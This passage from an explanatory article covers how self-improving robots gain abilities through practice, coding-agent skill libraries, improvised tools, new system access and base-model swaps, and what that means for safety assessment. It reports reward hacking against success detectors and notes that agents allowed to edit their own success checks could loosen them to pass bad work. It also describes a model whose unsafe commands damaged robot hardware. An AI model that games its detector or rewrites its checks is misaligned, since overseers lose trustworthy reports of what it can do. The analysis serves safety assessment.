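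Chen and colleagues trained these models on videos of people before adapting them to robots. The average success rate across seven real tasks, on a wheeled Stretch robot and a fixed Franka arm, was 81%, compared with 40% for a policy that only imitated the same demonstrations. The robots had human demonstrations of every task, so this is a gain in reliability. The method is also unlikely to take a robot far beyond what it can already do, because it corrects the robot only when it finds a similar enough success.

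RECAP, a method from the robot company Physical Intelligence, trains a policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from experts who step in when an attempt goes wrong. A value model labels each short stretch of movement good or bad, depending on whether it made enough progress. The policy learns from both kinds, with their labels, so that it can later produce the good kind.

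The project page *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares RECAP with the team's own method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, on $\pi_{0.5}$, a Physical Intelligence policy. RECAP raised the success rate from 62.7% to 68.0%, and the team's method raised it to 88.0%. To make the comparison fair, the team ran RECAP without the expert corrections. Part of RECAP's benefit may come from those corrections, so the result doesn't show much about how well RECAP works as designed.

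A September 2026 system goes further in letting the robot organise its own practice. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, gave a Franka arm eight tasks in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model looks at the table and works out which tasks are possible (other projects have coding agents run parts of the training). The software then chooses among the possible tasks at random, with weights

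$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\ 1-\hat p_i)$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the recent success rate on task $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum. A task with a 30% success rate gets a weight of 0.7, and one with 90% gets 0.1, so the robot practises the weaker task seven times as often when both are possible. This makes sense for learning. It also means that the robot spends most of its practice on the tasks it does worst, which is a poor arrangement if one of them involves glass or hot liquid.

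Fang and colleagues left the original policy frozen and trained a small add-on that adjusts its movements within a fixed limit. Another learned program, the critic, estimates how well things will go with the original action $a$ and with the corrected action $a'$. The robot uses the correction only if

$$Q(o,a') - Q(o,a) > \delta$$

Otherwise, it falls back on the original action. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged 20 attempts per task in each run. Improvement was much weaker when either the critic's check or the weighting towards difficult tasks was removed.

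All eight tasks were on a fixed list, and the robot had 50 demonstrations of each, so the gain is again in reliability. An assessor could test every task on such a list before practice begins. Fang and colleagues want future versions to discover their own practice opportunities and add tasks as the robot acquires new behaviours. The list would then no longer limit the robot's scope.

The clearest gain in scope comes from a simulation. In *EVOLVE-VLA*, Bai, Gao and Shou (2025) trained a policy on one group of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark and tested it on another group, with no demonstrations of the new tasks. The policy scored 0% at first and 20.8% after practice, which used a learned estimate of its progress as the reward. Supervised training reached 40.1% with one demonstration per task and 96.6% with 50.

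The rise from 0% to 20.8% differs in kind from the banana result because the policy had shown no success on the new tasks. Bai and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. The two groups of tasks may share basic movements, and the progress estimator still benefits from task-specific examples. The 20.8% is also an average, so it doesn't show that the policy learned every task in the group. Nobody has yet shown the same improvement on a real robot, though it would be surprising if it were possible only in simulation.

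In the same study, policies also learned methods that were not in the demonstrations, such as grasping a pot by its body instead of its handle. This could be a hazard on a real stove. It would also be easy to miss, because the task, object and hardware would still match the test record's entry for moving a pot. But the hazard analysis would be out of date, because it assumed that the robot would use the handle.

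### When the success detector is wrong

A robot that practises gets better at whatever its success detector rewards. For example, a robot learning to shut a drawer might try two movements. One shuts the drawer in 60% of attempts, and the detector recognises all of these successes. The other, a gentler push, always leaves a narrow gap that is hard to see on camera, and the detector counts the push as a success 80% of the time. The learning rule will favour the gentler push, so the logged success rate will rise from 60% to 80% while the true rate falls to zero.

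More generally, if a movement has a true success rate $q$, and the detector misses a fraction $\beta$ of successes and accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of failures, the recorded rate is

$$q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\alpha$$

A low average $\alpha$ is not enough for safety, because $\alpha$ differs between movements and practice favours those with a high $\alpha$. Measuring the detector's accuracy before practice may therefore underestimate its errors afterwards.

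Bai and colleagues document this problem with simulated robots. Some policies brought the scene very close to the goal and earned high progress scores, but failed under the simulator's exact rules. The researchers describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The simulator's rules could also be wrong, as when they accepted a book as shelved because its coordinates were within the permitted range, although it wasn't properly inside the shelf. The researchers noticed both problems because they had two ways of judging success, whereas a robot practising in a supply room may have only one.

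Their progress estimator compares two images and outputs a number for how much closer the second is to the goal. It was a poor detector at first, with an F-score of 0.04 on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. (The F-score combines the share of detected successes that were real with the share of real successes that were detected, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers improved it by saving a picture at regular intervals and comparing the current view with the latest saved one. They then added up the progress:

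$$v_i = v_{i-1} + (100 - v_{i-1})\frac{c_i}{100}$$

Here $v_i$ is the estimated percentage of the task completed and $c_i$ is the latest comparison, scored from −100 to 100. If the estimate is 60 and the comparison is 50, the new estimate is 80. An overoptimistic comparison can close only part of the remaining gap to 100.

This raised the F-score to 0.20, which is still very low. By the usual definition, a detector that labelled all 200 attempts as successes would score 0.67. Yet practice with the improved estimator raised success on long tasks from 85.8% to 91.3%, and to 94.4% when the researchers also began with short attempts and gradually lengthened them. Random errors seem to do limited damage because they average out over many attempts. Errors that consistently favour the same wrong movement are more worrying because averaging doesn't remove them.

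Some tasks may require better cameras or additional sensors. In the simulated peg task, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so they added a bonus from the simulator when it had. A real robot would need some other way to measure this, such as a contact sensor inside the socket.

Fang and colleagues used a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as the detector and gave it pictures from before and after each attempt. It judged 100 out of 100 test pairs correctly, and four other models scored between 95% and 98%. By the rule of three, a score of 100 out of 100 is compatible with an error rate as high as 3%, or about 14 wrong judgments in a practice run of 456 attempts. People also scored separate attempts that the robot didn't learn from. They measured 71.9% success at the end, close to the detector's 70.4%, so there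 was no sign that practice had inflated the scores.

Comparing pictures from before and after an attempt is a good way to check whether a robot completed its task, but the pictures don't show what happened in between. If a supply-room robot shoves a nurse's arm aside and delivers the gloves, a detector that uses only those pictures will record a success, and the robot will become more likely to repeat the movement. Counting unsafe events requires a separate detector that monitors the whole attempt.

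### Resets, supervision, wear and forgetting

Many tasks change the room so that it must be reset before the robot can practice them again. Fang and colleagues avoided most resets by choosing tasks that undo each other, but a person still had to step in 30 times during a six-hour run. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had left objects that were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

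A supply-room robot could practise opening and closing drawers all night, but it can't put spilled disinfectant back in the bottle and try again. Unsupervised practice is therefore likely to extend a robot's abilities much faster on tasks that are easy to reverse, and an assessor might look at those first.

Someone also has to keep the robot from causing damage while it experiments. Bai and colleagues warn that a policy's uncontrolled behaviour early in training could harm the robot or its surroundings, and suggest restricting its actions or having people oversee it. One operator watched three or four block-pushing stations, but those robots slid light objects around a table. The same ratio would be hard to justify for robots that lift boxes near hospital staff.

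The effect of practice on the hardware is less clear. Fang and colleagues' robot made 76 attempts an hour, which would come to nearly 13,000 in a week of continuous practice, but they give no figures for wear on the arm or gripper. Nguyen and colleagues list hardware degradation among the reasons a robot needs to keep adapting, so practice may help a robot compensate for wear but also add to it.

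More practice can make a robot worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could fall after peaking if training continued, and they don't know why. In Fang and colleagues' system, a minimum weight $\epsilon$ keeps the robot returning to tasks it has mastered, so the software can detect drops in performance. The original policy also stays frozen, so removing the add-on restores the earlier behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues see a wider trend towards small, reversible additions like this one.

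They also found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent the loss of safety-critical abilities. Returning to old tasks helps preserve an ability only if it is on the task list. The supply-room robot's habit of pausing when someone reaches for the same shelf probably wouldn't be on that list, and a detector that checks only whether the gloves reached the cart would score the robot the same whether or not it paused.

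## Skills written as code and kept in a library

Practice changes the numbers inside a policy, and nobody can tell what the robot has learned by reading them. A robot can also gain abilities through written programs. A language model builds a short program from ready-made functions, such as one that finds an object and one that moves the gripper to a position, and the robot runs it. If the program works, the robot keeps the useful parts in its skill library. The language model, which is the base model here, usually stays the same, so an assessor who checks only whether it has changed will miss the new skills.

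### From a failed attempt to a stored skill

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and several universities that works this way. In one simulated household task, the robot had to find a radio on a table and pick it up. A coding agent (a language model that can write code, run it and read the output) wrote the first program. Running it, the robot detected the radio but kept failing to reach it.

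ASPIRE records the inputs, outputs and camera images for every function call, so the agent could trace the problem. Detection had worked, but the route planner had returned errors because the robot's destination was too close to the table edge, where the planner keeps a gap to avoid collisions. The agent rewrote the program to try several directions of approach, and on the next run the robot picked up the radio. ASPIRE then stored this method as a skill for any task in which the planner fails near an obstacle.

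Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-REAL*, write a similar loop as an equation. In simplified notation:

$$(P_{k+1}, L_{k+1}, M_{k+1}) = U(P_k, L_k, M_k, D_k)$$

Here $P$ is the program for the current task, $L$ is the skill library, $M$ is a memory of what worked and what failed, and $D$ is the evidence from the latest run. $U$ is the revision the coding agents carry out. The base model does not appear on the left because the loop never changes it.

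Storing an agent's skills as code goes back to Voyager (2023), which built up a library of programs while playing the video game Minecraft. It set its own sequence of tasks and checked its own results. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the broader habit of keeping solved pieces to DreamCoder (2021), which added named subroutines to its library as it solved programming tasks. Attempts on a real robot take more time than attempts in Minecraft, and some can do physical damage.

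Some libraries store written descriptions instead of complete programs. An ASPIRE skill describes the signs of a failure, the repair, and when to apply it, sometimes with a sketch of the code. *EmbodiSkill* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores only written guidance, such as what must be true before an action can work. A frozen model reads the guidance at each task. Afterwards, a model compares the attempt with the guidance and sorts any lesson into one of four types: something new, a better way of doing something, an error in the guidance, or a lapse, where the agent didn't follow correct guidance. A lapse only adds a reminder to an appendix, while the other three types change the main text. With this method, a mid-sized open model completed 93.28% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a household benchmark.

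The method sorts by outcome, using successful attempts only to add or improve guidance and failed ones only to identify errors or lapses. It therefore has no category for a dangerous movement in a successful attempt.

### What a growing library adds and removes

Lu and colleagues tested whether stored skills help with tasks that the agent never practised. They built libraries from 0, 25, 50 and 90 short simulated tasks, then had the agent write one program for each of 20 longer tasks, with no chance to debug it. Average success rose from 4.7% with the empty library to 13.7%, 21.5% and 30.5% as the library grew. In one version of a task of putting two moka pots on a stove, the robot never succeeded with the libraries from 0 and 25 tasks, but it succeeded in 84% of attempts with the library from 50 tasks and in all of them with the library from 90. $N_\tau$ therefore grew even though nobody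 had asked the robot to learn that task.

Success rates fell on some tasks, which the averages don't show. In a task with mugs and two plates, success was 28% with the library built from 25 tasks and 0% with the one built from 90. Success at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket was 78% with no library, 2% with the library built from 50 tasks and 70% with the largest. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some entries may become stale or misleading and hurt performance on individual tasks. A robot can therefore lose an ability even if its library has only grown and its base model is frozen.

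Chance also affects what a robot learns. Lu and colleagues ran the same ten tasks three times with the same base model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, starting from an empty library each time. The average success rates were similar, at 62.8%, 67.4% and 59.2%, but the rates for opening the middle drawer were 0%, 100% and 0%. Two robots that start out identical could differ in the same way after a month of learning separately, so testing one wouldn't show what the other can do.

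Skills can also move from a simulator to a real robot. Lu and colleagues gave a coding agent three skills that ASPIRE had learned with a simulated arm, and had it program a real two-armed robot of a different make. With the skills, the robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 13, and moved a drawer in 11, up from none. It put a bowl on a plate every time, with or without the skill. The skills helped the agent write its programs, but it still had to debug them on the real robot.

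The same paper describes a robot learning to solve a Rubik's Cube over three sessions, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choosing the actions and writing down what it learned. The time per turn of a face fell from about 17 minutes to about 3. The robot made only 3 turns in the first session and 25 in the last, so part of that fall may have come from spreading the time spent inspecting the cube over more turns.

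### Coding agents in charge of real robots

In ENPIRE, Xiao and colleagues let coding agents rewrite the robots' training. The system ran on up to eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and its own agent. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie.

The agents first write the code that resets the scene and judges success, and people assess that code. After that, the agents work without people: they read research papers, change the training code, run the robots and copy good ideas from one another. They have unrestricted internet access and don't need a person's permission for each action. Fixed limits on the arms' movements and the gripper's force apply throughout.

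The best policies reached a 99% success rate, but the robot could retry up to eight times. If attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 40% of them would reach 99% with eight retries. Xiao and colleagues include retries to measure how well the robot recovers from mistakes. Retries also matter to a safety assessor, because each time the robot tries again to cut a zip tie, it could cut something else.

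In PyRUA-REAL, a researcher agent decides what to try next, and an engineer agent writes the programs and runs them on a pair of Franka arms. The average success rate was 91.1% across eight tasks, including folding a towel and stacking blocks. This figure pools attempts from successive revisions of each program, so it isn't the success rate of any program a robot would use at work. In one task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, a program alone failed all four attempts, but 10 of 17 attempts succeeded when GPT-6 Astra made decisions between the steps.

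Wang and colleagues also report that frozen programs averaged 84.4% on 42 simulated tasks. The components of this average differ between the paper's text and its results table, with precision tasks at 74.0% in one and 91.5% in the other, so the average is less certain.

For the other seven real tasks, the finished programs run without any language model, so an assessor can freeze one version and put it through 300 trials. This also makes the robot faster. Stacking blocks and playing tic-tac-toe took almost five times as long when an agent wrote code during the task. But until someone freezes a program, the agents may keep changing how the robot moves. In tic-tac-toe, they saved about 37 seconds per game by replacing a series of raised positions with one direct movement. Raised paths often keep an arm clear of objects on the table, so an assessor would want to repeat any collision tests after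 such a revision.

| System | What changes | What people still do | Who sets the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE, by Lu and colleagues | Task programs and a library of repairs | Choose the functions the agent can call; on the Rubik's Cube, give initial guidance and reset the scene | People supply a list and an agent chooses the order |
| ENPIRE, by Xiao and colleagues | Success checks and resets at first, then training code and policies | Supply examples of success and failure, and assess the checks and resets | People |
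| PyRUA-REAL, by Wang and colleagues | Task programs, skill library and memory | State the goal and the variations to cover; sometimes suggest a method | People, though agents choose the experiments |
| EmbodiSkill, by Ju and colleagues | Written guidance | Nothing within the revision loop | The benchmark |

People approve very few changes in these systems once learning starts. ASPIRE stores a repair only after a second agent has reproduced it, but that agent is also a language model. EmbodiSkill uses revised guidance immediately, whereas *ROBOBRIDGE* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first tests each revision against the current skill.

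Developers also have a reason to remove checks, which can slow development. Wang and colleagues added a reviewer agent that had to approve each program before it ran on the robot. The median wait between one trial's result and the next trial was 16.9 minutes with the reviewer and 3.4 minutes without. In 45 hours with the reviewer, the robot never got a disk onto a peg. Without the reviewer, it did so 2.8 hours after its first grasp test, though that run could build on what the agents had already learned.

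### Tasks and rewards that the robot sets for itself

In all four systems, people chose what the robot should learn. Some earlier systems automated that choice. Voyager's agent set its own tasks, and RoboGen (2023) used a language model to invent tasks and the simulated scenes to practise them in. Eureka (2024) automated the reward instead. A language model wrote a scoring rule, a simulated robot trained on it, and the model revised the rule using the training statistics. Xiao and colleagues point out that these loops ran in games or simulators, where a program can easily try thousands of things.

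ENPIRE has agents write their own scoring for real robots. A person supplies a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the success detector must be. The agent then writes the detector. For the zip-tie task, the detector checks from two camera angles whether the strap passes through the head, because a single view could be misleading. Once people accept the detector, the agents can use it but can't edit it.

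PyRUA-REAL allows its agents to edit their own success checks, and in one case this was clearly right. During a game of tic-tac-toe, the software mistook two touching rings for one and rejected a correctly placed ring, measuring an error of 80.6 mm against a limit of 25 mm. The engineer agent looked at the picture, found the mistake and rewrote the detection code. The new code measured an error of 5.7 mm on the same picture, and the agent did not change the limit. But an agent with that freedom could also pass a bad placement by loosening the check. The log would look similar in both cases, with a rejected attempt, an edit and an accepted attempt.

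If a robot sets its own tasks, as Fang and colleagues want their practising robot to do, its designers can't know what it will learn. The supply-room robot might notice an unfamiliar cabinet at night, set itself the goal of opening it, and know how by morning.

Even when people set the task, they may not know how the robot will do it. Lu and colleagues asked coding agents to write programs that would get a simulated book into a space too low for a robot hand holding it upright. Programs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 almost always failed. A program by Claude Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it in, which worked 68% of the time. In another task, a bowl and a box stood between a plate and its destination. Opus 5.5's program pushed them out of the way, while GPT-6 Astra's lifted the plate over them. A hospital robot that clears its path by pushing could knock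 a bottle off a shelf.

When nobody was available to help, PyRUA-REAL's agent, working with real robot arms, worked out how to push hard-to-grasp disks into a better position. It later reused the technique in tic-tac-toe. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether people help a robot affects which skills it keeps.

### How 20 skills become 8,420 chains

A planner can run stored skills one after another, so a new skill also brings new sequences. Suppose the supply-room robot can chain up to three of its 20 approved skills, in any order and with repeats. The number of possible chains is

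$$20 + 20^2 + 20^3 = 20 + 400 + 8{,}000 = 8{,}420$$

If the robot learns five more skills, the number becomes

$$25 + 25^2 + 25^3 = 25 + 625 + 15{,}625 = 16{,}275$$

A library with 25% more skills has 93% more chains, because most chains have three steps and the number of three-step chains grows with the cube of the number of skills ($1.25^3 \approx 1.95$).

At two minutes per trial, testing one chain 300 times takes ten hours. If every trial is clean, that is enough to support an unsafe rate under 1%. Testing the original 8,420 chains this way would take 84,200 robot-hours, or 9.6 years for one robot working day and night. The five new skills would add 7,855 chains and another nine years. A three-step chain would probably take longer than two minutes, so these totals are likely to be too low. Testing only the five new skills on their own would take 50 hours, but assessors would then have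 results for all 25 skills and no direct evidence about any of the new sequences.

### Which chains need a test of their own

Testing every chain would be a waste of effort, because tests of single skills often carry over. If each step starts in conditions like those in its own trials, the chance of an unsafe event somewhere in the chain is at most the sum of the chances for the steps:

$$p_{\text{chain}} \le p_1 + p_2 + p_3$$

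If each skill is as safe in a chain as it was in its own trials, three skills with unsafe rates under 1% give a chain with an unsafe rate under 3%. A chain needs its own test when an earlier skill changes the room, the objects or the robot in a way that a later skill's trials didn't include. For example, a robot that opened drawers, picked up boxes and drove safely in separate trials might open a low drawer, pick up a large box that blocks its camera, and then drive into the drawer.

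Few chains of skills are both possible and harmful. Many are impossible. For example, a robot with one gripper can't pick up a second box while holding the first. Many others are harmless, such as opening a drawer, closing it and opening it again.

Preconditions remove the impossible chains. A precondition is something that must be true before a skill can start. Suppose eight of the 20 skills pick something up, eight put something down, and four open or close drawers. Picking up and using drawers require an empty gripper, and putting down requires a full one. A robot that starts with an empty gripper has 12 possible first steps. Eight of them fill the gripper and leave eight possible next steps, while the other four leave 12. That makes

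$$8 \times 8 + 4 \times 12 = 112$$

chains of two steps. Of these, 80 end with an empty gripper and 32 with a full one, so there are

$$80 \times 12 + 32 \times 8 = 1{,}216$$

chains of three steps. The total is 1,340 instead of 8,420, so one simple rule has removed 84% of them.

Grouping skills reduces the number further. Two skills can share a group if the same things can go wrong with both, as with objects in a test entry. The eight pick-up skills might form two groups, one for light boxes and one for bottles. The put-down skills might form another two, for shelves and for carts, and the drawer skills one more. Under the same gripper rule, these five groups give $3 + 7 + 19 = 29$ kinds of chain. Testing each kind with 300 trials, spread across the skills in each group, would take 290 robot-hours in total, or about 12 days.

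This saving depends on new skills fitting the existing groups. A skill for picking up another kind of sealed box fits one of them, so it adds no new kind of chain. But if the robot learns to open a bottle of disinfectant that stands in a holder, that skill needs its own group, because none of the old skills could cause a spill in that way. The number of kinds of chain then rises from 29 to 56.

The new skill also affects the old ones. The assessors tested picking up bottles with the caps on, and none of the robot's skills could take a cap off. Now picking up a bottle needs a new precondition, that the bottle is closed. Nobody had to write that down before, so someone has to check which old skills relied on it.

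The robot's software also has to enforce a skill's preconditions. ASPIRE's notes on when to apply a skill help an agent decide whether a repair is likely to be useful, but the agent can ignore them. Ju and colleagues needed a separate category for cases in which an agent had valid guidance and didn't follow it. An ordinary program that reads the gripper's sensor and blocks the skill unless the precondition is met would be more dependable.

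Even then, a coding agent may be able to bypass the library by writing a new program from the basic functions. The functions it can call then set the limit on what it can do, so assessors should record them as part of the tested envelope. Some need particular attention, such as one that Xiao and colleagues gave their agents in a kitchen simulator to turn off collision avoidance. They reserve it for short movements involving contact and for known errors in the collision model. On a hospital robot, a program that called this function at the wrong moment could make a tested skill unsafe without changing the skill's own code.

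## New tools, new hardware and borrowed abilities

A list of the functions a robot can call restricts it less than one might expect. In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave a robot arm five functions: finding an object's position, finding its size, opening the gripper, closing the gripper and moving the gripper to a given point. When they asked for a milk carton beyond the arm's reach, the robot picked up a hammer and used it as a hook to drag the carton closer. The robot had not practised this, and nobody had written a skill for it.

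A robot may gain abilities in this way from any object it can hold, an account on a hospital's computer system, a skill copied from another robot, a new base model or a replacement gripper.

### Tools that a robot improvises or designs

Xu and colleagues' system, RoboTool, gives GPT-4 a written description of the scene and of the robot's limits. One module works out which limit stands in the way, a second makes a plan, a third calculates positions and a fourth writes the code. The researchers tried it on an arm and a four-legged robot, with tasks that were impossible without a tool:

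| What the robot couldn't do | What it used | Successes in 10 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a milk carton | A hammer as a hook | 7 |
| Reach a can | A stick, to push the can onto a strip of paper that the arm then pulled in | 7 |
| Reach a button | Magnetic blocks, joined into a stick | 8 |
| Cross a 0.4 m gap between sofas (its limit was 0.1 m) | A surfboard as a bridge | 7 |
| Climb onto a high sofa | Two boxes as steps | 8 |
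| Push a heavy cube | A surfboard as a lever over a yoga roller | 9 |

The average success rate was 77% on the real robots and 87% in simulation. Without the module that identifies the limit, the simulated rate fell to 42%. That module also helped the robot avoid using tools it didn't need, for instance when a gap was small enough to walk across.

This kind of robot looks for a tool mainly when it reaches a physical limit, and hazard analyses often rely on those limits. For example, if assessors ignored the top shelf of the supply room because the arm couldn't reach it, the robot would try to reach it with a stick.

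Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VLMgineer*, had a vision-language model invent the tools as well. For each task, the model proposes several tools and several sequences of arm positions for using each tool. A simulator scores them, and the model alters or combines the best designs for the next round. A bare two-finger gripper failed most of the 12 simulated tasks. The model's designs included a cage for pulling a cube closer and a scoop with raised sides that kept balls from rolling out.

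On a normalised measure of progress, these tools did 24.3% better than ready-made ones, which were available for four of the tasks, and 64.7% better than tools that the model designed from people's written instructions. Neither figure is a success rate, and all the tests took place in simulation. The score covers only progress on the task, with the distance the arm travels as a tie-breaker, so a design would not lose points for having a sharp edge.

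*PhysToolBench* (2025) describes models' understanding of physical tools as largely unexplored. Work has since continued on improvising tools, in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), and on designing them, in *Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization* (2026).

### Why limits measured at the gripper stop applying

Suppose the supply-room robot's arm reaches 0.8 m, and the assessors measured its speed and force at the bare gripper. If the robot then picks up a stick that extends 0.4 m beyond the gripper, its reach grows to 1.2 m, and the area it can sweep grows by a factor of $(1.2/0.8)^2 = 2.25$. People who stood at a safe distance from the bare arm may now be within range.

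The tip of the stick can also move much faster than the gripper. If the wrist turns on the spot at 2 radians per second, or about a third of a turn, the gripper hardly changes position, but the tip moves at

$$v_{\text{tip}} = \omega L = 2 \times 0.4 = 0.8\ \text{m/s}$$

A speed limit that applies only to the gripper's position wouldn't slow this movement at all.

A lever multiplies force. If the arm pushes down with 50 N at a distance of 0.6 m from the pivot, and the load is 0.1 m from the pivot on the other side, the force on the load is

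$$F_{\text{load}} = 50 \times \frac{0.6}{0.1} = 300\ \text{N}$$

A pointed tool concentrates force. A force of 50 N spread over a 500 mm² gripper pad produces a pressure of 0.1 N/mm², which is uncomfortable at worst. The same force applied through the 1 mm² tip of a pair of scissors produces 50 N/mm². The robot's motors are equally strong in both cases, and a force sensor at the wrist would give the same reading.

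RoboTool needed no training on hammers, so a similar robot could have used one when it was first deployed if a hammer had been within reach. Rerunning version 1.0 with the same hammer would show whether the ability is new. Either way, the ability is outside the tested envelope because the entry for that task lists no tools.

### Doors, lifts and ordering systems

A hospital might give its supply-room robot access to the lifts. The robot's arm, policy and skill library would not change, but it could drive onto every ward. If it has 20 approved skills and the hospital has ten wards, there are 200 combinations of skill and ward, none of which the assessors have tested. With logins to other systems, the robot could also unlock a medicine cabinet, start a centrifuge or order stock without making any new movement.

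Li and colleagues list the misuse of tools and skills among the threats to robots with this kind of access, with dangers that include unsafe commands to software interfaces and physical damage. Their survey is largely about attackers, but a robot could also do harm without being attacked, for example by ordering concentrated disinfectant instead of the diluted kind. The injury might happen a day later, when a nurse opens the bottle and the robot is on another floor. A safety filter would not prevent this, because it only changes the robot's movements.

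The risks are greater in laboratories. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) say that one reason to track what language models can do with robot arms is that malicious users could use them to produce dangerous chemical or biological agents. If a robot that could only carry vials is given control of the instruments, it no longer needs a person to run them.

The hospital's IT department can grant such access without telling the manufacturer, and doing so doesn't change the robot's software version. The test record therefore needs a field listing each system that accepts commands from the robot and which commands it accepts. It should include the commands because permission to check how many gloves are in stock is very different from permission to buy them.

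### Skills copied from other robots and other companies

Suppose a robot in one hospital learns to open disinfectant bottles, and the manufacturer copies the skill to 500 robots that each use it 20 times a day, or 10,000 uses a day in total. If one use in 10,000 is unsafe, the fleet will average one unsafe event a day. If the only evidence is 300 trials without an unsafe event, the rate could be as high as 1%, or 100 unsafe events a day.

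A fleet also produces evidence quickly. Supporting an unsafe-event rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 uses without an unsafe event, which a fleet would reach in three days and a single robot in years. But those uses would take place around staff and patients, and the calculation works only if the robots record every unsafe event and are similar enough to count as one sample.

A skill that is safe on one robot may not be safe on another. The first robot might have worn, slippery gripper pads and have learned to squeeze hard to compensate. On a robot with new pads, the same squeeze could crack a bottle. A robot can also acquire skills from people its owner has never dealt with. Nguyen and colleagues describe DexHub, a public hub where people upload recordings of robots they have steered in simulation. Policies trained on such recordings can work on real robots.

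Outside companies could also sell finished skills. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) built packages similar to such products. After a coding agent writes and debugs a skill in simulation, the researchers freeze its files and test it on table layouts sampled after the freeze. To pass, a skill needs a 95% success rate and no safety stops. They obtained passing skills for four of seven tasks. On the hardest of the other three, every attempt scored between 78 and 95 out of 100 but set off between 3 and 16 safety stops.

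Three of the frozen skills then ran without the model that wrote them. They succeeded in 148 of 150 simulated trials when ordinary code ran them, and in 147 of 150 when a cheaper model from another company decided when to call them. A skill can therefore still work after moving to a system with a different base model. But the cheaper model read only a description of each skill, not its code. If a description didn't mention that the skill tips the bottle, the model couldn't take that into account.

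Each package includes a list of hashes, short codes computed from its files. Editing a file changes its hash, and the software checks the hashes before every run. Matching hashes are good evidence that the robot is running the files that passed the exam, but not that those files suit this robot and this room. A buyer's robot may also lack the workspace, joint and dropped-object monitors that the exams relied on.

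### A new base model under an unchanged robot

A manufacturer can also replace the base model without changing anything else. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers connected three general-purpose language models to a simulated two-armed robot without training any of them on robot data. At each turn, the model received three camera views and the arms' position, and chose where the grippers should go next. Simple software with no learned parts turned this choice into joint movements.

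The tests used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks with 50 attempts each. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 22.48%, higher than any of the 40 robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The best of those policies, DM0.5, had 19.34%. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, had 0.88% with the same interface. DeepSeek-Flash had 1.92% in a test with only ten attempts per task.

The comparison with the public policies isn't quite even, because the language models also received a written description of each task and how it was scored. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 is fairer, since both had the same information. Switching a robot from the weaker model to the stronger one would raise its success rate from almost zero to more than a fifth, with no change to its body.

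Switching systems can also remove abilities. Astra succeeded in 31% of open-ended tasks, compared with 2% for DM0.5, but in only 4% of precision tasks, compared with almost 17% for DM0.5. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no public robot policy exceeded 1%. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped when it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged hardware. Nobody was hurt. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success. The sample is too selective to give a failure rate, but the team had the impression that Astra understood the tasks better than it could safely carry them out, and a model like that will attempt many tasks it can't yet do.

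Leet and colleagues compared nine models by having each control the same physical two-armed robot in six tasks. In the bowl-stacking task, five of the models succeeded in at least 70% of trials and the other four in at most 25%. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Sol was in the weaker group and GPT-6.1 Sol was in the stronger one, though an owner could easily mistake the change from 6 to 6.1 for routine maintenance.

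Much of the difference came from how the models checked whether they had grasped the bowl. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to pinch the thin rim, and the gripper's reading was the same whether or not it had caught anything. The stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding and tried again.

The best average score in this study was 48.4%, counting partly completed tasks. Record scores had doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't continue for long on a scale that stops at 100%, but it means a robot could go from failing a task to usually completing it after switching to a base model only a few months newer.

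A slower model can cause a different problem, overheating. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, but the arms sometimes had to hold a strained position for long periods while it decided, and occasionally one overheated. Tests of the robot's movements alone could miss this because the damage happened while the robot was not moving.

Leet and colleagues limited how far an arm could move in one action, to protect equipment and people. That may help explain why they could finish their trials when Zhang and colleagues couldn't, though the two teams also used different robots and software. In both studies, the language model chose every movement. If the language model only planned and a separate policy moved the arm, a new language model would mostly change which skills the robot used and in what order.

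### When the robot's body changes

Nguyen and colleagues call drift in the robot's body a fifth route to harmful change, in addition to four that researchers had already found in software agents. A robot's software relies on a model of the robot's body, including the length of the arm and the zero position of each joint. This model becomes wrong when a part wears, a sensor drifts or a technician fits a new gripper.

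Small errors matter. If the shoulder joint is off by one degree, a gripper 0.8 m away misses its target by

$$0.8 \times \frac{\pi}{180} \approx 0.014\ \text{m}$$

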